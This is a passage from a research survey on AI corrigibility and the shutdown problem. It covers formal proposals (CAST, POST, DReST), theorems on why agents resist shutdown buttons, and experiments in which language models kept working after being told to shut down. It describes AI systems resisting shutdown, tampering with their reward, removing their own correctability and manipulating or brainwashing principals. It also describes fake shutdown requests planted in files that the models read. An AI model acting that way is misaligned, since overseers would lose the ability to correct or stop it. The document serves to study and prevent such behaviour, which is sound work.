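The proposal easily meets the first two conditions, because the AI has no incentive to disobey or block the button. It less clearly meets the fourth, on successors. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to build subagents that also seek shutdown, since a badly designed subagent would pose the same risks to it as to people. But an AI that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what a subagent does after that. They also concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so they present their approach as a route to safety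 that doesn't require corrigibility.

### Keeping the principal in control

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a similar AI that he calls Sleepy-Bot. He thinks even a superintelligent Sleepy-Bot might switch itself off without much effect on the world. But he also thinks such agents tend to be useless, and that one built slightly wrong could still be dangerous. In *0. CAST* (2024), he introduced his own proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target, in which the agent's only goal is to empower its principal, the person or group responsible for it, to "freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts, and actions".

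The agent does useful work because following the principal's instructions is part of keeping the principal in control. If asked for a cup of coffee, it checks that doing so won't burn or upset anyone, then fetches it. It would also report faults in its own design and repair a broken shutdown button, which the five conditions don't require. But if asked for a bioweapon, it would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, then build it. Harms considers misuse probably the greatest weakness of the approach. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose the same goal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

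Harms thinks it is a mistake to combine this goal with others. Many mixtures of goals are stable. For example, an agent that values paperclips at 60% and staples at 40% has no reason to stop caring about staples. Correctability is different because it puts the agent's other goals at risk. Suppose an agent values its task at 100 and remaining correctable at 10. It expects its principal to make a correction that would halve what it achieves by its present standards. If the agent removes its own correctability, it loses 10 and saves 50. Harms also thinks the parts of corrigibility depend on one another, so adding them separately is like building an animal from organs grown one at a time.

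Hudson disagrees, claiming that nearly any goal has a corrigible version. Hudson's transformed agent avoids the calculation above because it cares only about the reward for its present choice, which includes a bonus for accepting updates. Harms's argument is therefore a reason against adding correctability to a far-sighted agent's other goals as one more thing to weigh, but it doesn't show that every combination must fail.

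### Measuring power

Harms also tried to express the goal as a formula. He starts with the principal's power in circumstances $x$. A value function $v$ gives a score to each outcome in some domain, such as what the principal eats. Let $a_v$ be the action that someone with values $v$ would take, and let $d(a, v')$ be the outcome if a principal whose real values are $v'$ takes action $a$. In this simplified notation, his definition is

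$$\text{power}(x) = E_{v, v' \sim Q}\big[\,v(d(a_v, v')) - v(d(a_{v'}, v'))\,\big].$$

The expectation averages over two independent draws, $v$ and $v'$, from a fixed distribution $Q$ of possible value functions, in which simpler ones are more likely. It also averages over any randomness in the actions and outcomes. Both terms measure how well things go according to $v$, but the principal acts on $v$ in the first term and on $v'$ in the second.

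Harms illustrates the measure with a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her food. In a smaller version of his example, she wants either pizza or broccoli, with equal probability under $Q$. The meal she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. She orders the meal she wants unless someone interferes.

| What the servants do | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve what she orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
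| Serve what she orders 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Read her wishes from her face and ignore her orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Force her to order pizza, and serve it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If Alice's servants read her face and always bring her what she wants, she still has no power, because her orders make no difference. This is why the formula lets the world respond to $v'$ in both terms. An agent gets credit only for responding to what the principal does, so it can't score well by working out her wishes and then overriding her.

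The fixed distribution $Q$ also removes an incentive for the agent to make Alice's tastes more random. If the formula used the real probabilities and Alice were certain to want pizza, $v$ and $v'$ would always be the same and her power would be 0, so the agent could raise it by randomizing her tastes.

The full measure scores a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for how the agent acts in every situation, against a null policy $\pi_0$ of doing nothing:

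$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \big(E[\text{power} \mid \pi] - E[\text{power} \mid \pi_0]\big) \cdot \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

The first factor counts only the power that the agent adds. The second measures how similar the principal's likely values are under each policy. It equals 1 if they are the same and approaches 0 as they diverge, which is meant to prevent brainwashing. Suppose Alice's meals would be random without the agent, and she mumbles, so the agent gets her orders right 70% of the time. The agent scores $0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.2$. A drug would make her speak clearly but would also change her tastes. The first factor would rise to 0.5, but the second would fall to 0.2, so the score would fall to $0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.1$.

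In the three-step shutdown model, an agent with this goal keeps the button working and doesn't shut down early, because then it couldn't respond to other orders. If the principal presses the button, the agent shuts down. Harms points out that this goal leaves out the useful work the agent should do before the press. When he extended the measure to many steps by averaging over time, the agent gained a reason to ignore a shutdown order, since later versions of the principal would lose a powerful and obedient assistant. He suggested giving most of the weight to the present moment.

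### How the measure fails

Harms warned from the start that the measure was certainly wrong. In 2025 he reported that it rewards an agent for ruining the world, a much worse fault than those he had listed.

Suppose the servants can also bring Alice a revolting meal, worth −10 to her whatever her tastes. They read her real wishes and bring the revolting meal if her order matches them. Otherwise, they bring what she ordered. In the first term, her order comes from $v$ and her real wishes are $v'$, so they match half the time, which gives $0.5 \cdot (-10) + 0.5 \cdot 1 = -4.5$. In the second term they always match, which gives −10. Her power is therefore $-4.5 - (-10) = 5.5$, compared with 0.5 for obedient servants. Yet Alice gets the revolting meal whenever she orders what she wants, as people usually do in real life. The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because nobody has changed her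 tastes.

As in the repairs to indifference, the problem comes from subtracting a term. Anything that makes the second term worse raises the score, and that term represents the normal case, in which the principal's actions match their values. Obedient servants can exploit the subtraction too. If they prepare both meals so that anyone who wanted the other one would value the meal served at −10, her power also comes to 5.5. Harms had noticed this second effect in 2024 but wasn't sure how much it mattered.

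Harms considered two repairs. One is to drop the second term, which gives obedience a score of 1 and the sabotage −4.5. But when the principal's instructions are unclear, the agent would favour whatever most simple value functions favour. Since resources help with most goals, it might accumulate power until the principal made things clearer. The other repair is to draw a third, independent set of values to stand for the principal's real wishes in the second term. In Alice's case, the sabotage then scores 0.25 and obedience 0.5. But this version is more complicated and keeps the minus sign, and Harms thinks it still doesn't capture what power means. He recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale, though he still supports the goal it was meant to express.

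One reader suggested subtracting only half of the second term. This works with two possible meals, where obedience scores 0.75 and the sabotage scores 0.5. But with three equally likely meals, the sabotage again scores higher, at about 2.3 to obedience's 0.8. The reader also acknowledged that an agent with this goal could still accumulate resources and give them to its user.

The original measure has the same fault, because a principal has more power when the agent can do more with each order. An agent could therefore raise its score by collecting money and computers for a principal who never asked for them. Potham and Harms intend the agent to acquire resources only as its principal directs, but the formula doesn't require this. The verbal definition concerns power to fix flaws in the agent, while the formula measures power over whatever domain it is applied to, such as meals. In *5. Open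 Corrigibility Questions*, Harms (2024) asks whether "empowerment" captures corrigibility at all.

The similarity factor penalises an agent for discussing the history of philosophy with a principal who changes her mind as a result, and for protecting her from other people's manipulation. It can even encourage brainwashing. If the agent did nothing, people would probably replace it with another AI, which might change their values over the years. The agent would then have a reason to produce the same changes itself, to keep the similarity high.

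### Whether the definition needs human values

Part of the appeal of corrigibility is that designers wouldn't have to work out what people value before building a safe agent. This is only true if they can define "power", "manipulate" and "freely" without knowing what people value.

Power looks like the most promising goal. Harms's distribution $Q$ depends on how simple each value function is, not on what any actual person wants. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* uses no value functions. It defines corrigibility as the maximum possible mutual information between the human's policy and the AI's policy at a later time, which is how much knowing one could tell you about the other. But if the human can tell the AI to adopt either of two policies, an AI that always adopts the one requested and an AI that always adopts the other both score one bit. Telling them apart requires an account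 of what the human wants, or at least of what the instructions mean.

Manipulation is harder to define. Harms imagines a robot on a grid where a person walks around planting flags. If the robot stays where it started, the person is no worse off than if the AI controlling it didn't exist. Once it moves to do its own work, it has to guess where the person wants to go so that it doesn't block them. In conversation, the agent has to guess what people are trying to think about, since even true statements can mislead or distract them.

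In a discussion of the measure, a reader objected that this brings back the problem corrigibility was supposed to avoid. Harms conceded that the agent would need at least a rough understanding of human values, but said it could learn this, so its designers wouldn't have to supply it in advance. That is an advantage, but the agent would still need a way to tell which changes count as manipulation. A philosophy teacher and a propagandist may both change a student's values, and an exact record of those values before and after doesn't show which one manipulated the student. A natural test is whether the student would endorse the change on reflection, but applying it requires a judgement about the student's values.

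Another reader proposed that each instruction come with a limited amount of approved influence. Harms liked the idea but worried that a propagandist might pay the agent to use all of that influence for brainwashing. He would start with uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a narrow set of tasks and train the agent to be passive everywhere else. This might work as a training method, but it leaves "manipulation" undefined.

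Harms uses "freely" to mean that nothing physically constrains the principal and nothing external manipulates their values or controls what they can consider, so the same difficulty applies to this term. He gives the example of a man who wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An agent that satisfied preferences might rearrange it anyway, while a corrigible agent should follow his instructions and leave his brain alone. If his instructions are clear, the agent therefore doesn't have to decide what he really wants. But it may have to choose what to tell him before he gives any instructions, and then it has to judge which influences would leave him free.

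## General results on the limits of utility functions

The failures described so far each belong to a particular design, and a better design might avoid them. Some more general results show how any agent that meets certain broad conditions would treat a shutdown button. No such result can cover every agent with a utility function, because any behaviour, including perfect obedience, maximises some utility function over whole histories. Each result therefore needs an assumption about what the agent cares about, and how much it proves depends on that assumption.

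### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, and after a press it shuts down at once. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4, and a press has probability 0.1 if it tries to prevent one, 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Its options are then worth:

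- Prevent: $0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 9.4$
- Leave: $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 7$
- Cause: $0.1 \cdot 10 + 0.9 \cdot 4 = 4.6$

The agent tries to prevent a press. If shutting down were worth 12, the three values would be 10.2, 11 and 11.8, and the agent would try to cause a press.

This is unsurprising for an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley's First Theorem reaches the same conclusion from six weaker conditions:

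1. Option Set Independence: how the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses those predictions to evaluate its present actions.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it left the button alone or tried to influence it.
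4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. Transitivity, as defined earlier.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Backward Induction makes the agent in the example treat its three actions as a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of continuing. The third and fourth conditions let it ignore other differences between the actions. Better Chances then makes it prefer the 90% chance. The argument doesn't use utilities or require completeness or continuity, so it applies to many agents that don't maximise expected utility, whenever they have a preference between continuing and shutting down.

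An agent has no reason to influence the shutdown button if it is indifferent between shutting down early and shutting down late. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and Option Set Independence. For example, suppose an agent can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, at most 6 are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to influence the button. Real agents needn't have such tidy preferences, but an agent that cares about many differences in its work will usually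 care about when it shuts down.

The Third Theorem deals with interference with the button that uses up something the agent wants, whereas in the First Theorem interference uses up nothing it wants. It again assumes completeness, transitivity and Option Set Independence, and adds that the agent is somewhat patient and cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. Suppose an agent would rather achieve 8 now and 13 later than 10 at each step, and would rather achieve 10 at each step than 12 now and 7 later. In another possible run, it achieves 10 now and then shuts down. If the agent likes this run no better than 10 at each step, it prefers 8 now and 13 later to shutting down, so it will accept 2 fewer now to stay on. If it likes this run better than 10 at each step, it also prefers it to 12 now and 7 later, so it will accept 2 fewer now to shut down. The more patient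 the agent, the more it will give up. Thornley says only that this "suggests" the agent will spend resources on the button, since the theorem concerns preferences between runs and not what interference would achieve.

Thornley uses the theorems to look for a condition that designers could drop. He thinks an agent that violated Backward Induction or Better Chances would be of little use. He thinks the same of an agent without even minimal patience, though Hudson's short-sighted agent, which can still plan far ahead, appears to be an exception. The correction term in indifference violates Option Set Independence, so these theorems don't apply to it, but it still has other failures. Thornley himself chooses to drop completeness.

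### Correction towards many targets

People may want to correct an agent by redirecting it to any of several goals, not just by shutting it down. A small model shows why few reward functions allow this. A reward function here is what the agent maximises, not the feedback it gets in training. In the model, an agent has ten steps and ends in one of three places, A, B or C. At the first step, it can disable the channel through which people correct it and then move freely. If it leaves the channel working, people replace its policy with a target policy that takes it to a place they have chosen.

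The agent is weakly corrigible to a target policy if at least one of its optimal plans leaves the channel open, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. Suppose it gets 2 for ending in A, 5 for B and 3 for C, and people want it in A. Accepting correction yields 2, while disabling the channel lets it reach B and get 5, so it is not even weakly corrigible to A.

If the reward depends only on the place, the agent is weakly corrigible to A only when no other place is worth more. When three different rewards are assigned to the three places, this is true of a third of the possible assignments, and with $n$ places the fraction is $1/n$. Strict corrigibility is impossible, because an agent that disables the channel can still walk to A. If people want to be able to send the agent to any of the three places, even weak corrigibility requires all three to be worth the same, which makes every plan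 optimal and leaves the agent no reason to prefer one.

The reward could also depend on whether the agent accepted correction. The agent is then strictly corrigible to A if ending there after a correction is worth more than all three uncorrected endings. This holds in a quarter of the possible orderings if all four values differ. The agent can be strictly corrigible to all three targets if every corrected ending is worth more than every uncorrected one. But an agent with this reward is rewarded for correction itself, so it has a reason to manipulate people into correcting it when they would normally leave it alone. Designers could remove that reason by making each corrected ending worth as much as its uncorrected counterpart, but this makes strict corrigibility impossible again.

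The model assumes that people's choice of target doesn't depend on what the agent does. If their choice does depend on the agent's actions, the agent has less reason to avoid correction, because some available correction may suit it, and more reason to steer people towards that correction. The argument also assumes a reward that stays fixed when the agent's surroundings change. Attainable utility preservation doesn't fit that assumption. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing would lead to an immediate shutdown, preventing the shutdown changes those abilities a great deal, so the agent incurs a smaller penalty by allowing it. The penalty encourages the agent to accept shutdown only in a narrow range of situations.

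### What an indifferent agent must give up

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* concerns two conditions that designers might want an indifferent agent to meet. Let $U$ be the utility function that describes the agent's task, and suppose the agent should be indifferent to some event, such as a button press.

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected $U$.
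- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected $U$ than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

An agent that violates the second condition may be giving up utility to change the probability of the event. Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they can make an agent's preferences cyclic.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent should be indifferent to which country wins, but it can bet on the result by sending a courier to either one. The courier is a pacifist who urges the king he visits to surrender, which leaves that king's country with a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

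| Courier goes to | Bet on | $U$ if Northland wins | $U$ if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the sane pure bets condition requires the agent to bet on Southland, which is worth 0.8 instead of 0.1. Weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer sending that bet to Southland, because it gains the 0.1 fee whoever wins. But once the courier is going to Southland, the same two conditions require the agent to bet on Northland and to prefer sending that bet to Northland, which brings it back to the first row.

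The same construction works for any $U$ that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so the result covers every agent without circular preferences, whether or not it maximises expected utility. The result shows only that no such agent can meet both conditions in every possible situation. An agent might still violate one of them only rarely or harmlessly. The agent with the 2015 correction does not satisfy sane pure bets. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is.

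Giving up the sane pure bets condition may even be desirable. In the discussion under the proof, one reader imagines an AI that can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or by releasing a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans make it very unlikely that anyone will press the shutdown button, and the virus works sooner. If the chance of a press is the same under both plans, the condition requires the AI to release the virus, because it takes into account how likely a press is but not how the AI made it unlikely.

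### An agent that can tamper with its reward

Nayebi motivates his own design with a result about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. Proposition 1 of his paper covers any finite world that the agent may observe only in part, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The world contains three special elements:

- An action that switches the agent off and yields 0 from then on.
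- An action that rewires the reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary one.
- Some states that people consider catastrophic but that the reward function scores as positive.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five shutdown conditions across all worlds of this kind. His proof has three parts. First, the agent won't switch itself off if continuing is worth more than 0. Second, it will rewire its reward whenever it can. For example, if ordinary rewards are at most 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the rewired reward is 3, working without rewiring is worth at most $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while rewiring is worth 30. Third, if a sufficiently valuable resource lies behind a catastrophic state, the agent will enter that state to reach it. Nayebi extends the result to worlds whose behaviour depends on the entire past.

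The proposition is weaker than it first appears, because much of the conclusion follows from how he describes the world. Nobody presses a shutdown button in that world. Switching off is the agent's own action, and an agent that prefers not to switch itself off unprompted is doing what the third shutdown condition requires. The third part also needs a world in which the agent can't rewire its reward first, since rewiring gives twice as much reward as the resource in his proof. The second part is the most important, but it applies only to agents that count whatever reward they will later receive. Holtman's agent evaluates the future with its current reward function, so it places no value on a larger number produced by a different one. The result is best read as a warning about agents that maximise a reward signal they can tamper with.

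### Whether the theorems predict resistance

Thorstad doesn't dispute Thornley's proof, but argues that it doesn't support the claim that AI systems will be hard to shut down when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. His reason is that nobody in Thornley's setting has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to obey.

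A request could change what the agent believes. The earlier agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4. If an urgent request convinces it that continuing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe valued at −100, the value of continuing falls to $0.9 \cdot 10 - 0.1 \cdot 100 = -1$, and the agent prefers to shut down. A request could also change which histories the agent compares. An agent that respects people's wishes might not care before a request whether it tampered with the button, but it will care afterwards, because tampering then means defying somebody. It then violates the third of Thornley's six conditions.

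Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if one also assumes that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues that it will be hard to build agents that always do what people want. As Thorstad points out, that is a much weaker claim, because an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want without causing a catastrophe.

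The point about beliefs has a good answer in Thornley's framework. The probabilities in his lotteries are the agent's own, so they can reflect whatever it has learned from a request. The First Theorem still applies after the request, and in the example it now predicts that the agent will try to cause a press. An agent that still prefers to continue will still try to prevent one. What the agent does depends on its utility function as well as its beliefs. If the function is wrong and scores the outcome people fear at 10, the agent learns from a request that people object, but has no reason to lower the score. Carey's faulty AI had this problem and took the risky path whatever the human told it. Thorstad's version also has the human speak before the agent can touch the button. An agent that expects a request it won't want to follow may act earlier to stop people from making it.

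The point about histories is harder to answer, because Thornley agrees that an agent averse to manipulating the button would escape the theorem. He doubts that anybody could be confident of having trained a sufficiently general and strong aversion, because people understand little about what training produces and many things might count as manipulation. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

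Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley asks what would make people sure that an agent will leave the button alone, and an agent that probably respects human wishes doesn't meet that standard. Thorstad asks whether catastrophic resistance is likely. He is right that the theorems don't show that it is, since they give no probability that an agent will meet their conditions and still prefer to continue after a warning.

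The same gap affects arguments that count reward functions. Thorstad discusses a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent in a situation it never met in training. For any reward function that favours shutting down there, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to makes a sufficiently patient agent avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, most of the reward functions that fit the training data favour staying on. Predicting that a trained agent will avoid shutdown then requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of these functions. Thorstad considers this implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection also applies to the fractions in the model with three places, which give the share of reward functions that allow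 correction, not how often developers will produce one.

### Shutdown tests on language models

The most comprehensive experiment Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

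A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Explaining that the models could shut down by continuing to request problems was enough. Giving a reason also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the original results as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when people make both the request and their reasons clear. He adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which resistance did no significant harm.

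Newer tests use more varied tasks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserts a shutdown request into recordings of an agent at work and tests what a model does next. The model can check a signature to find out whether the request comes from its trusted operator. The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks and from sessions with real developers. The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six different requests at ten points in each recording. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

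Uncertainty about who sent the request made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another set, they hid a fake request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
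|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that keeps working may be guarding against an impostor, and some of the most obedient models were the easiest to fool. But doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of the failures are mild. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown. In about a quarter, it said that the task came first. One model was warned that it had almost used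 up its budget and must stop, but it decided to finish its fix quickly. The reasons models give may not be their actual reasons, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave none.

These tests relate only indirectly to the theorems. Thornley's theorems concern what an agent does before anyone presses the shutdown button, and assume that it shuts down once someone does. *ShutdownMod* measures whether models stop when told to, and gives them no way to influence whether the request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, so the results don't show how they would treat a goal they had acquired by accident in training.

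No test could refute the theorems, because they only establish what follows if an agent meets certain conditions. A test could show whether a particular system behaves like such an agent, but obedience alone is hard to interpret. A model that stops when asked might be averse to defying people, as Thorstad expects. It might also have no preference about shutdown, or it might have concluded from the request that stopping serves its goal. Only the first two explanations would give reason to expect the model to leave the shutdown button alone when it disagrees with people. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where a model could tamper with it. This would be closer to Thornley's choice between preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone, especially if researchers varied how much the model could achieve by staying on.

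## Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's Second Theorem implies that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be indifferent about when it shuts down, so Thornley proposes dropping completeness. His agent ranks histories in which it shuts down at the same time, but leaves histories of different lengths unranked, no matter how much we improve one of them.

### Leaving lengths unranked

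Thornley uses "preference" as shorthand for behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when those are the only options. It lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

He illustrates this with ice cream. He picks at random between pistachio and plain mint, and between pistachio and mint choc chip, but always takes mint choc chip over plain mint. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, while mint choc chip would need a higher score than plain mint. An agent that was merely indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, and preferred mint choc chip to plain mint, would always choose mint choc chip over pistachio.

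Thornley's lack of preference between pistachio and mint has a limit, since he would always choose pistachio over mint with raisins. His proposed agent lacks a preference between histories of different lengths no matter what they contain. If it cares only about paperclips, it prefers ten paperclips to five when it shuts down at the same time in both histories, but it chooses at random between five paperclips in a short history and a million in a long one.

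Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is what earlier sections called a history. POST places almost no restriction on the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley sees this as its main advantage over training an agent to do what people want, or to dislike resisting shutdown, since both depend on complicated human preferences. He offers POST as a third line of defence in case they fail.

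The length of a history can depend on when the agent receives a shutdown signal, not on when it stops working. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot gets the signal at the fifth step. Its history has the same length whether or not a car hits it at the second step, so it can prefer to avoid the damage by waiting for a gap in the traffic.

### Why the agent would not resist at random

An agent that chooses at random between histories of different lengths might also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley replies that, outside training, an agent's actions almost never determine the length of its history. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but both lengths are possible either way. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give some probability to exactly the same lengths, and POST doesn't require an agent to choose at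 random between same-length lotteries.

He argues that a competent agent will always face choices of this kind. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise that probability by conditionalisation. Even if God announced that the agent's history would have that length, the agent would not believe it and would accept a ruinous bet against it.

The argument is good for an agent with textbook probabilities, but a trained network might treat "stop now" and "copy yourself to another server" as simply choosing how long its history will be, and then might choose between them at random. Whether training prevents this is an empirical question.

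Thornley also has to show that the agent will choose to allow shutdown. He assumes that competent agents don't give up anything to shift probability between things they have no preference between. For example, if an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to decide which free flavour you get, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't give the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. If the agent likewise won't give up anything to shift probability between lengths, it satisfies what Thornley calls Neutrality. Given two same-length lotteries, the agent always chooses one that is at least as good as the other for every possible length and better for some length.

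Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents not to give anything up for such shifts. A coffee-fetching agent that doesn't care which of two identical cups it gets will learn not to bribe the barista for the left one, because the bribe wastes the user's money. This analogy is weaker when applied to shutdown. The user doesn't care which cup the agent brings, but users often do care whether an agent has time to finish a job, so ordinary training could reward an agent for giving something up to keep running.

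### Neutrality+ and a worked case

Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better in a short run and the other in a long one. Thornley extends it to a condition called Neutrality+. He assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among lotteries over histories of any one length $l$. This gives a utility function $u_l$ for each length. With two further conditions, transitivity and a weak form of independence, he proves that the agent chooses X over a same-length lottery Y whenever

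$$\sum_l u_l(X \mid l) > \sum_l u_l(Y \mid l).$$

The sum runs over the possible lengths without weighting them by probability. Suppose leaving the button alone yields 3 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and the two are equally likely. Preventing a press lowers the yield by 1 in either run and cuts the chance of the short run to 0.1.

| | Short run | Long run | Expected utility | Sum under Neutrality+ |
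|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | $0.5 \cdot 3 + 0.5 \cdot 10 = 6.5$ | 13 |
| Prevent a press | 2 | 9 | $0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.9 \cdot 9 = 8.3$ | 11 |

An expected-utility maximiser prevents the press. The neutral agent ignores the shift in probabilities, so preventing the press only lowers its utility by 1, and it doesn't interfere with the button. It would do the same even if the long run were worth a million.

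Designers have to put utilities on a common scale before adding them across lengths. They can train the agent to be indifferent between, say, an extra dollar in a short run and an extra dollar in a long run. They can also give some lengths more weight than others, so that the agent plans as though those lengths were more likely. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, although the agent's own beliefs can be accurate.

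Such an agent can still invest. If it can add 1 dollar to a user's account now, or 3 dollars at the next step if it is still running, the sums are $1 + 1 = 2$ and $0 + 3 = 3$, so it waits for the 3 dollars. Armstrong's and Holtman's agents would also invest, but they plan as though they will never be shut down. The neutral agent takes early shutdown into account, with a weight that its designers can set. It resembles the causally indifferent agent in *Human Control* in this respect.

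An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ also ranks every pair of same-length lotteries. If Thornley is right that competent agents face only such pairs once deployed, the agent's preferences over the options it then faces are complete. The incompleteness matters in training, where it is supposed to lead the agent to learn to ignore the probability of shutdown.

### A reward for varying the length

An ordinary reward function gives an agent no reason to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced one that does, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same short game many times, and each time it chooses a length it has chosen before, its reward shrinks. In round $i$, a score of $c$ earns

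$$\lambda^{\,N - (i-1)/k} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the best score available for the length the agent chose, $N$ is how often it has already chosen that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ makes a perfect short run earn as much as a perfect long one before the discount. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run five times in a row. Another perfect long run would earn $0.9^{2.5} \approx 0.77$, while a perfect short one would earn $0.9^{-2.5} \approx 1.30$.

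The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with more than one round, every policy that maximises expected reward does this.

They tested the scheme on simple agents in nine gridworlds, small mazes with coins to collect. In one, the game lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long game. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. They measured neutrality as the entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. After training on 2,048 series of 64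 games, the agents were both useful and neutral. The agents did not need many more games to learn to collect coins effectively than agents with an ordinary reward did.

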